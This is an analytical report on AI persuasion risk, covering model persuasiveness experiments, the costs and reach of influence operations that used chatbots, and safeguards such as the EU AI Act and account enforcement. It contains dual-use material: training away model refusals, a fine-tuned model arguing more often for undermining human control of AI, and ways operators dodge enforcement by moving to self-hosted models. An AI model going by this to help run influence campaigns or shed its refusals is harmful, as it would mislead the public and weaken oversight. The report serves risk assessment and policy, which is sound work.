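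Small adjustments can change willingness a lot. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the task as research and one urging the model to try hard, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75%. Having the model reason at length before replying cut the rate from about 90% to about 25%. The other two models stayed near zero at every level of reasoning. Willingness also rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini Pro over a year, with no overall trend, so a developer can't assume that an update will leave it unchanged.

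A developer needs to measure both how often a model attempts to persuade and how far it moves opinion when it does. In an invented example, model A attempts to persuade in 90% of cases and moves opinion by 5 points when it does, while model B attempts it in 5% of cases and moves opinion by 10 points. For someone who asks once, A has an expected effect of 4.5 points and B only 0.5. But someone who can get around B's refusals, or who has its parameters and can train the refusals away, gets the full 10 points.

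For this reason, developers sometimes test a version of a model without its safety training. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary by the GitHub user hugobowne of Anthropic's tests, describes such a test of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessors at running influence campaigns but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. The fully trained version refused from the start and completed almost nothing, so its score shows how strongly it refuses but gives very little information about its ability.

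Persuasion post-training may also make a model more willing to attempt persuasion. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics, then ran a version of APE with no instruction to persuade. The model attempted persuasion on 59% of conspiracy claims, up from 23% before fine-tuning, and on 33% of claims in favour of undermining human control of AI, up from 25%. The rate on plainly harmful claims rose from 0% to 4%, but that is only about four claims and could easily differ in a second training run. The fine-tuning took at most a few hours on one chip.

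That study covers one model and doesn't measure whether the attempts worked. Still, someone who tunes a model to sell products or raise money could end up with one that argues for conspiracy theories unprompted. Testing only the original model would miss this.

### Models persuading other models

Some evaluators avoid the cost of human trials by using a second model as the listener. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models this way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The persuader tried to reverse the listener's attitude in one test and to change its vote in the other. The table shows six of the ten models.

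| Persuader | Average attitude shift (score) | Success at changing votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 5.21 | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4.87 | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 4.37 | 91.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 3.64 | 94.4% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 2.69 | 65.3% |

Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, changed far more votes than Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters and succeeded 71.4% of the time. This seems to support weak scaling, but a low score could also mean that a model declined to argue wholeheartedly, so the test may measure willingness as well as ability. Liu and colleagues also describe GPT-5.2 and Claude as larger than the two ByteDance models, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's size.

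The rankings from the two tests don't match well either. Across all ten models, their rank correlation is about 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude is second in the attitude test and seventh in the voting test.

A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the listener. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, using records of how people with different personalities had responded. The average shift fell by about 60% for the 7-billion-parameter listener and by 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The training also changed the ranking. Against the larger listener, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first to seventh of eight persuaders, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from sixth to first.

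Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested on Americans, xAI's were the least persuasive. With model listeners, however, Grok 4 beat OpenAI's model in both tests. This comparison is rough because the topics and the versions of GPT-5 differed, so the results don't clearly contradict each other. But they give no reason to trust the model listeners' ranking.

An evaluator could check model listeners against people by having the 17 models from Hackenburg and colleagues' compute comparison persuade model listeners on the same issues, then testing whether the effects correlate with those measured in people. If the correlation were high, companies could use model listeners to screen new versions and keep human trials for unusual-looking cases. Until someone does this, model listeners can't replace people, though they could help find faults in a test before participants see it.

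### A test programme suited to weak scaling

If large models were always the best persuaders, testing each new frontier model would be enough. Under weak scaling, post-training can matter more than size, so a useful programme would compare at least these versions in the same experiment:

- a small open-weight model as its developer released it
- the same small model with persuasion post-training
- the previous frontier model
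- the new frontier model as released
- the new frontier model with persuasion post-training

The programme also needs to test human persuaders, because comparing two models doesn't show whether either is more persuasive than the people a campaign could hire.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. A sensible target is 1.6 percentage points, the gain that the pooled slope predicts from ten times the training compute. For two groups of equal size:

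n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people per group, σ is the standard deviation of opinions within a group and δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 30 points:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 2.56 ≈ 5,500

Adjusting for people's prior opinions reduces this number. If opinions before and after are correlated at 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18 points, and n falls to about 2,000. The 18-point figure is realistic, since the margins of error in the comparison of AI with expert persuaders imply a value of roughly 17.

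| Difference to detect | Example from the experiments | People per group, σ = 30 | People per group, σ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 pp | two versions of GPT-4o | 1,150 | 415 |
| 1.6 pp | ten times the compute | 5,500 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 pp | the two Llamas after the same tuning | 22,000 | 7,900 |

The programme needs 12,500 participants: 2,000 for each of the five versions, 2,000 in a control group and 500 talking with human persuaders. Paying them £12 an hour for 14 minutes each would cost about £35,000. The human persuaders, the recruitment platform and the data for a reward model would be extra. The data could cost more than the trial, but a frontier developer could easily afford the whole programme.

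The human group can be smaller because the differences are larger. With 500 conversations against 2,000, the trial could detect a gap of about 2.5 points, which is smaller than the 4.6 points by which elite debaters trailed AI. The number of persuaders also matters. If five canvassers held 100 conversations each, the result would mostly reflect those five people. For the same reason, participants should be spread over many issues.

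Running the full programme after every update would be excessive, but a smaller trial could detect the largest changes. About 415 people per version are enough to detect a difference like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, and paying them would cost around £2,300. A developer could also run APE on every update, since it needs no participants.

A small trial is risky if the company treats an inconclusive result as a pass. Kowal and colleagues cite Google's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google reported that the model tried to manipulate people more often than its predecessor but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. On one measure, however, the odds of changing someone's view had more than doubled, with error bars that covered almost the whole chart. Kowal and colleagues think the model probably was more effective, but the data are too weak to confirm this or rule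 it out.

A rule that requires action only after a statistically significant increase rewards companies for running small trials, which are less likely to detect one. It would be safer to judge a model by the top of its confidence interval. If a new model scored 1 point above the old one, with a margin of error of 3 points, the company would have to plan for a lead of 4 points or test more people.

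One way to set a danger level is to compare new models with the small tuned model, which anyone with enough skill can already use. A company could add safeguards when its new model is more persuasive than that baseline by a chosen margin, say 3 points. This would focus on the risk that the release adds. But the baseline would rise as open-weight models improve, so every new model could pass even as models in general became much more persuasive. Including a fixed human baseline in every trial would at least make that rise visible.

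## Influence operations by actors with few resources

Argument B is that cheap persuasive models make low-resource actors more dangerous, because a lack of persuasive skill had held them back. But an influence operation takes more than skill. Its operators have to produce content, hold accounts to publish it from, reach people, keep them in conversation, shift their opinions and make the shift last. A cheap persuasive model makes content almost free and conversations more effective. It does little to help operators find an audience, and most of the documented operations reached only a small one.

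### Producing content

A conversation with seven 300-token replies, each chosen from 12 drafts by an 8-billion-parameter model, takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Chips run far below their rated speed when they generate text, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. If an Nvidia A100 reaches 10% of its rated 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the drafts take:

(4 × 10¹⁴) / (0.1 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 13 seconds

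At $1.80 per chip-hour, that costs less than a cent. Ten thousand such conversations would take 36 hours and cost about $65. A home computer a tenth as fast would need about two minutes for each one. Since a conversation lasts around nine minutes, the computer could handle four at once. It would finish 10,000 conversations in 15 days and use perhaps $30 of electricity.

These figures leave out the cost of reading the conversation before each reply and the cost of scoring the drafts, which is probably higher than the cost of writing them. But even a tenfold increase would bring the total to about 6 cents. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid about 5 cents a conversation to run their chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*.

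Hiring people to hold the conversations costs far more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of models with expert persuaders, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. One person would need about 2,300 hours to hold 10,000 of them, which would cost £28,000 at the £12 an hour that the researchers paid ordinary online workers. Propagandists in poorer countries pay lower wages, but using a model still saves them a lot of money. The first premise of argument B, that persuasive models are cheap to obtain and run, is therefore right about running costs.

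### Reaching people

Chen and colleagues studied what it costs to get people to talk with a political chatbot. They recruited people in three ways and compared the cost per persuaded voter with that of unskippable YouTube adverts.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
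| Meta adverts offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey platform | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube adverts | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The effect is the change, about a month later, in the share of people who support a policy. Finding someone to talk to made up almost all of the cost of a conversation. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter with ordinary Meta adverts would have fallen from $74 to $73.

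The chatbot looks cheaper than YouTube adverts because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its full effect in real life, while the adverts would keep only 1% of theirs. In the experiments, people had to watch the campaign video and pay attention to it, which viewers at home often don't. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in real life, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, at which YouTube adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, conversations recruited through ordinary Meta adverts would cost more than $500 per persuaded voter.

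Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. People recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people who came from Meta, and real voters are probably more like the Meta group. Newer models do somewhat better. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, frontier models were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the college-tuition question. That gain is small compared with the 14-fold difference between the experts' median and lowest guesses.

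Reaching many people is harder still. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the rate they paid, that would cost about $4 million, which a national party could afford but a low-resource actor could not. Prolific is cheaper per vote but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes.

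Covert operators run fake accounts to avoid paying for attention. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms control access through log-ins and identity checks, so a model may never reach the people it could persuade.

### Reach against persuasiveness

Suppose an operation holds 10,000 conversations and each moves opinion by 10 points, for a total of 100,000 points. It could increase the total with a better model or with more conversations:

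- A model trained with ten times the compute adds 1.59 points per conversation on the pooled slope, for a total of 115,900. That is 16% more.
- Twice as many conversations give a total of 200,000, or 100% more.

An operator could match the better model by holding about 1,590 extra conversations, which would cost around $5,900 at ordinary Meta advert prices. By Heim and Koessler's estimates, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $63 million more than one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

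A small operation would rent such a model rather than train one. Paying a few extra cents per conversation for a 16% gain in persuasiveness is well worth it when finding each person costs several dollars. Persuasiveness multiplies an operation's reach, so a 50% gain in either is worth the same.

An operation's audience can grow far more than its persuasiveness. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in conversation, the strongest was about ten times as persuasive as the weakest, and the larger ones were mostly within a factor of two of each other. Audiences range from a few dozen people to many millions. The researchers make the same point about online content in general, where exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure.

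Persuasion post-training with a reward model made Llama-3.1-8B 51% more persuasive, but collecting the training conversations would cost an estimated £84,000 or more. At $3.68 per conversation and $1.30 to the pound, an operation would need to hold nearly 60,000 conversations before the gain in persuasion covered that expense. A small group would benefit from a tuned model that someone else had published, but seldom from making its own.

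### How long the shift lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had talked with AI or human persuaders about British policy five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's advantage over human persuaders had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

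The researchers didn't preregister this follow-up, and many participants didn't return. But people who had talked with AI came back at the same rate as those who had talked with humans, so dropout is unlikely to explain AI's remaining lead. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

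The persuasive effect seems to decay more slowly over time. In the earlier experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% each month, only 1% would have remained after five months, but the new follow-up found about one-seventh. The two results come from different models and issues, so the shape of the decay curve is uncertain.

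Timing matters a great deal to an operator. When messages reach voters in the last week of a campaign, most of the shift in opinion lasts until they vote. An operator who wants to change what a country thinks about a war has to reach the same people again as the effect fades, and pay for their attention each time. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question for future research.

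The steps combine by multiplication:

total lasting shift = people shown the invitation × share who talk × effect per conversation × share that lasts

Suppose an operation reaches a million people and 0.9% respond, as on Meta. If each conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and 15% of that shift remains after some months, the lasting shift totals about 13,500 points, or just over a hundredth of a point per person reached. The low response rate reduces this total far more than the fading of the effect does. A more persuasive arguer would not raise the response rate, because people decide whether to start a conversation before they hear any arguments.

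### Documented operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI publishes similar reports about ChatGPT. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. The table shows eight operations with very different resources.

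| Operator | What the model was for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| One person in Bangladesh | Claude: at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three |
| One person in Kenya | Claude: political posts in batches of 50 | Category One |
| French advertising agency | Claude: at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Category Two |
| Istanbul technology company | Claude: a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysia | Category Two |
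| Iranian opposition network with its own media | Claude: posts, profiles of individuals and live chats | Category Two |
| Russian coordinator in the Central African Republic | Claude: daily scripts for a local radio station | Category Four |
| Iranian operation with seven fake journalists | ChatGPT: editing and pitching nearly 100 published articles | Category Four for the articles, Two for social media |
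| Russian front organisation with local staff in Latin America | ChatGPT: internal reports and some public material | Category Five |

The first two operators most resemble the low-resource actors in argument B. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a program that generated false news in fixed batches, for videos aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no sign that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. The Kenyan operator used the same method to praise a government minister and to advertise shops. Both produced far more text than one person could write unaided, but neither seems to have reached many people.

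Operations with more money produced more content but didn't get much more attention. The French agency published in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences, probably depending on who was paying. Most of its articles drew little visible engagement. The Istanbul company's own software recorded millions of views for one Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify that figure.

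The operations with the widest reach had human staff or an established outlet. The Russian coordinator in the Central African Republic could put a script on FM radio the same day. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the organisation in Latin America hired local people to interview experts and write reports without knowing they were working for a Russian operation. OpenAI found evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. It was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five.

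The Iranian operation is close to a controlled comparison because the same people used the same chatbot for both its articles and its social media comments. The articles reached Category Four because about a dozen real outlets carried them, while the comments reached only Category Two. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI also found that, across 30 operations since early 2024, those that got into traditional media usually reached larger audiences than those confined to social media.

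None of these reports measures a change in anyone's opinion. The categories describe where content travelled, and wide reach is little evidence that readers believed it. The operators' own claims are also unreliable. Some of the Russian group's internal reports took credit for incidents it had nothing to do with, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions misleading calculations that seemed to inflate the campaigns' results. People who sell influence, or who report to a superior, have good reason to exaggerate it, so an operation may keep running without being effective, and its survival is weak evidence that it works.

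Operators often used the model for supporting tasks rather than persuasion. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site and to remove phrasing that might reveal they were Russian speakers. A Chinese operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write code for managing accounts, tidy lists of links and write work reports.

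Only one case in the table resembles the persuasion experiments. The Iranian opposition network had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking with an AI. The network didn't need to find an audience, because the contacts already knew and trusted the man whose name was on the account. Anthropic gives no measure of whether the conversations changed the contacts' views, and the experiments can't be used to estimate this, because their participants talked with strangers.

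### The US midterms of November 2026

Before the US midterms, officials worried that better models would make foreign interference more effective. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner's warning that AI could help foreign actors plan operations and choose audiences, though it wasn't clear that anyone was yet using it this way against the midterms.

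Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht* reports that the analysis firm Graphika attributed two probably AI-generated videos to Storm-1516, a Russian network. The videos made false accusations against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In mid-October, the social network X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it linked to suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns.

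The effort seems to have achieved little. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that US intelligence agencies judged the foreign attempts minimal overall. According to Graphika, three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Talarico won, but that doesn't prove the videos had no effect, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them.

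The clearest figures on reach come from Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring. It examined about 274,000 posts on six races from the end of August to mid-October. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that roughly one post in nine looked inauthentic, but real users received 99.8% of the views on X. If the share of fake posts on X was similar to the overall share, the average fake post got about a sixtieth of the views of a real one. Cyabra didn't establish who ran the accounts or how many used AI, though some belonged to people posing as someone else.

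Domestic campaigns could easily pay for an audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated adverts backed by more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, in an election that Democrats won decisively. Researchers and strategists found many of the adverts too absurd to believe, which may have put voters off. The adverts are weak evidence about persuasive chatbots because they were videos rather than conversations and their sponsors had plenty of money. They show, however, that paid reach alone does not guarantee success.

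### What AI companies can't see

All this evidence comes from detected operations. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, describes threat reports as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics. These reports are biased in several ways, and not all in the same direction.

Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, so the ordinary ones may have reached even fewer people. But it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and some might have grown. Skilled operators are also more likely to escape notice. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told CNA that some interference in the midterms may come to light much later, or never.

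An AI company can see an influence operation while the operators are using its model to plan and write. Once the content is live, Anthropic, for example, has to rely on public information and on what other companies share. A social media platform can see the accounts and the number of views, but often can't tell which model wrote the text. Neither company can see what readers believed before and after reading the content, so even if the two cooperated fully, they could measure how many people it reached but not whether it persuaded them.

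Operators also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different ones at different stages of their work. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation because OpenAI had passed on a tip about someone returning to its platform after a ban. Companies that share information can track such a person across their services, but not to an open-weight model running on the person's own computer.

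Privately run models are the largest gap in argument B, because an operator who uses one has no account to lose and meets fewer refusals. Claude declined to name real people as militants for the Russian coordinator in Bangui, and it resisted parts of the work on the Malaysian platform. A model whose refusals someone had trained away would have complied in both cases. Every case in Anthropic's report involved Claude, so the report can't show how many groups have already switched to privately run models.

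### How far behind open-weight models are

People who can't train or safely rent a frontier model have to wait for someone to publish an equally good one. How long they wait depends on what that model has to match.

Without persuasion tuning, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model released in summer 2024 was about a point less persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and nearly 4 points less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Growing compute adds 1.1 points a year to the persuasiveness of frontier models. At that rate, the gap with GPT-4o equals about ten months of progress and the gap with GPT-4.5 more than three years, although extra compute explains only about a third of GPT-4.5's lead.

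These are old models, and neither the comparison with expert persuaders nor the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues included an open-weight one. The current gap in persuasiveness between open-weight and closed models therefore has to be inferred. If open-weight developers are six months to a year behind in compute, the pooled slope implies a deficit of 0.6 to 1.1 points. The deficit would be larger if closed developers also have better post-training, and smaller if a good reward model becomes public.

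A deficit of 1.1 points is a small disadvantage for an operator. If the frontier effect is 10 points, the operator could make up for the deficit with about 1,200 extra conversations for every 10,000. On these figures, low-resource actors can expect to have most of today's frontier persuasiveness within about a year, and the delay gives the public only slight protection.

### Whether skill was the barrier

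Serious evidence supports the second premise of argument B, that low-resource actors lacked persuasive skill. Frontier models moved opinion nearly three times as far as ordinary online workers did, whom a small group might otherwise recruit. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. For a group with a fixed audience, using AI would be equivalent to having two or three times as many volunteers.

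Fluency was a barrier too. The Burke Institute's operators produced parts of its site without AI, and those parts called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Operators who use a model well no longer make mistakes like that. Anthropic also concludes that AI let actors with few resources run much larger operations than they could have managed without it.

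But most of this concerns labour and language. The lone operators in Bangladesh and Kenya had all the text they could use and still reached almost nobody outside their own accounts. In the recruitment trial, fewer than one person in a hundred talked to a chatbot that was about as persuasive as a real campaign advert. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher interviewed by CNA, calls reach the first hurdle and expects most small operations to fail at it. For anyone trying to sway a mass public, attention was harder to get than text, and a cheap persuasive model does not make it easier to get.

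Argument B is more convincing for two kinds of actor, because the model supplies what they lack. The first, such as a local radio station or a small party with a contact list, already has an audience but lacks staff. The second needs to persuade only a few particular people, as the Iranian opposition network did with one activist's contacts.

Chen and colleagues expect the risk to rise as more people use chatbots, because it may become easier to get someone to talk with one. If the response rate to an invitation like theirs rose from 0.9% to 9%, an operation's total effect would grow tenfold even if the model didn't improve.

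## Safeguards that do not depend on training compute

Governments, AI companies and social media platforms can limit an influence operation's reach or persuasiveness without knowing how much compute was used to train the model. This is hardest when the operator runs a small open-weight model on a private computer.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI whatever the size of the model. One prohibition concerns systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Using such a technique is illegal if it:

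- distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Since 2 February 2025, the ban has applied to companies that supply such a system and to people who use it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI-generated sexual images but left this one unchanged.

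Most of the persuasion in the experiments would probably be legal. A model that changes someone's mind about rent control by listing facts hasn't impaired their ability to decide. A model that impersonates a real activist is clearly deceptive, but prosecutors would still have to show significant harm, which is hard when opinion on a policy has shifted by only a few points. Harm is easier to show in fraud cases, because the victim makes a specific decision and loses money.

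The ban applies to a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama as much as to GPT-5, but enforcing it requires finding the operator. There may also be a loophole for volunteers, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. An unpaid activist with a political bot might claim this exemption, but someone who regularly earns money from the work could not.

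### Disclosure duties

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties are relevant to persuasion:

- Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can detect. For systems already on the market before 2 August, the deadline is 2 December 2026.
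- Organisations and professionals who use AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The Article 50 duties apply to finished systems, so they have no compute threshold. Fine-tuning the small Llama used far too little compute to trigger a model developer's duties, but under Article 50 a company becomes a provider if it modifies an existing system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission also counts bots on social networks as interactive systems, and free open-source systems are not exempt. A model's parameters alone are not a system, so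 publishing Llama does not give Meta a duty under Article 50.

The duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI applies only when they interact with it directly. If a volunteer reviews the model's drafts and sends them personally, the recipients are legally talking with a human. This takes more labour than running a bot, but much less than writing every message.

A covert operator would ignore Article 50, but the article still gives authorities an offence that is easier to prove than manipulation. They need to show only that the bot failed to identify itself, not that it caused harm. National authorities would usually handle such a case, while the EU's AI Office supervises companies that develop both the model and the chatbot, such as OpenAI.

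### Whether disclosure reduces persuasion

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), and it had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

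The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than the ones people will see in practice. A later experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), avoided this problem by using the EU's own label design for AI content. In the week before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. The researchers could rule out the label's effect being larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

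In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. A label might matter more if people believed they were talking with a human, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment in which conversations were similarly persuasive whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI.

Some older research points the other way. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which readers judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can still be influenced by an argument they judge unpersuasive, so the two newer experiments, which measured opinions before and after, are better evidence about influence.

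Disclosing the chatbot's purpose had a much larger effect. A third group in the British experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

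The researchers can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. The order to hide the goal may have been especially off-putting, and an honest campaign wouldn't give such an order. Still, the result suggests that a law should require chatbots to disclose their purpose as well as their artificial nature. The Commission's guidelines partly do this by expecting AI agents to disclose whom they act for. Large companies and registered campaigns could comply with such a law, and auditors could check their chatbots' instructions, but someone running a small model in secret wouldn't comply or submit to an audit.

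### Account enforcement by AI companies

AI companies check the requests people send to their models for signs of misuse, and trace and suspend linked accounts. This works for any model, large or small, that a company runs on its own servers. Firms that host open-weight models for paying customers could do the same.

Suspending an operator's access to a model is a weaker deterrent when persuasiveness depends little on scale. Open-weight models are perhaps 0.6 to 1.1 points less persuasive than the largest models, so a suspended operator can download one and lose little persuasiveness. Switching still requires hardware and some technical skill, and the operator loses a strong model's help with coding and planning. Investigators can also find the operation's social media accounts, which platforms can then remove regardless of which model the operator uses next.

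Nobody has measured how much this enforcement reduces influence operations overall. Closer monitoring would catch more operators, but it would also mean examining more of ordinary users' political conversations and wrongly suspending some journalists, researchers and legitimate campaigners.

### Fake accounts and identity checks

Social media platforms are better placed to act against a self-hosted model, because its operator still needs accounts to reach people. Platforms can look for accounts that share phone numbers or internet connections, post at the same times or promote the same links. None of these signs depends on which model wrote the text. Platforms can also make new accounts harder to get by requiring a phone number, payment card or identity document.

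Identity checks and faster account removal could matter more than the price of the model. In an invented example, a fake account costs 10 cents and is used for 20 conversations before the platform removes it, adding half a cent to the cost of each conversation. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $10, the added cost would be 50 cents per conversation, roughly ten times what Chen and colleagues paid per conversation to run their chatbot. Removing accounts after five conversations instead of 20 would raise it to $2. That is still less than the $3.68 per conversation the researchers paid for recruitment through ordinary Meta adverts, so some operators would carry on, but groups with very little money might not.

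Identity checks create serious problems for other people. Dissidents, whistleblowers and victims of abuse may need to hide their names, and a platform that stores identity documents may lose them to hackers or have to hand them to a government. Some people have no documents at all. A less intrusive rule would apply only to accounts that message large numbers of strangers, and would let verified users keep a pseudonym in public, though the platform would still know who they were.

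Identity checks also miss operators who use real identities. An advertising agency can have its own employees open accounts, and people can sell or lend theirs. If someone takes over a trusted person's account, verification may make the impersonation more convincing.

A platform could also limit how quickly accounts send long messages to strangers. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of elite debaters' messages, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10. The remaining effect would still be useful to an operator, who can run many slow conversations at once.

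### Conversation data and reward models

The conversations and opinion scores used in persuasion post-training are expensive to collect, so controlling access to them is a natural safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute already keeps most transcripts from the comparison with expert persuaders private, which also protects the personal data in them.

Publishing the study's 18,978 conversations would save others about £53,000 in participant payments, assuming 14 minutes per conversation and £12 an hour. That sum is trivial for a large developer but an obstacle for a small group. Withholding the data therefore mainly hinders actors with few resources, and only while better sources are scarce. Anthropic's collection of persuasive arguments is already public, although it contains single texts rather than conversations.

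Withholding most of the transcripts does limited harm to science, because outsiders can still repeat the main experiment and rerun the statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, 24 example transcripts and the measures they had computed from the rest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused the most effective prompt and 60 of the issues from the team's earlier British experiments and again found a large effect.

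However, other researchers can't fully check the finding that the number of factual claims explains most of AI's advantage. Software extracted those claims from the transcripts, and without the text they can't recount the claims or look for a different explanation, such as better answers to objections. Publishing anonymised transcripts without the opinion scores would help, but someone might link the two by matching published measures, such as the number of claims in each conversation. It would be safer to let approved researchers run analyses on a secure server without copying the text.

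Reward models need at least as much protection as the data used to train them, because anyone who has a trained reward model no longer needs the data. Developers of closed models can refuse to let them be fine-tuned as persuasion reward models, but that control will weaken if an open-weight reward model turns out to work too.

### Releasing open weights

Keeping the parameters of future models private may come too late to prevent misuse for persuasion. The parameters of Llama-3.1-8B are already public, and withholding those of the next small model would not remove existing copies.

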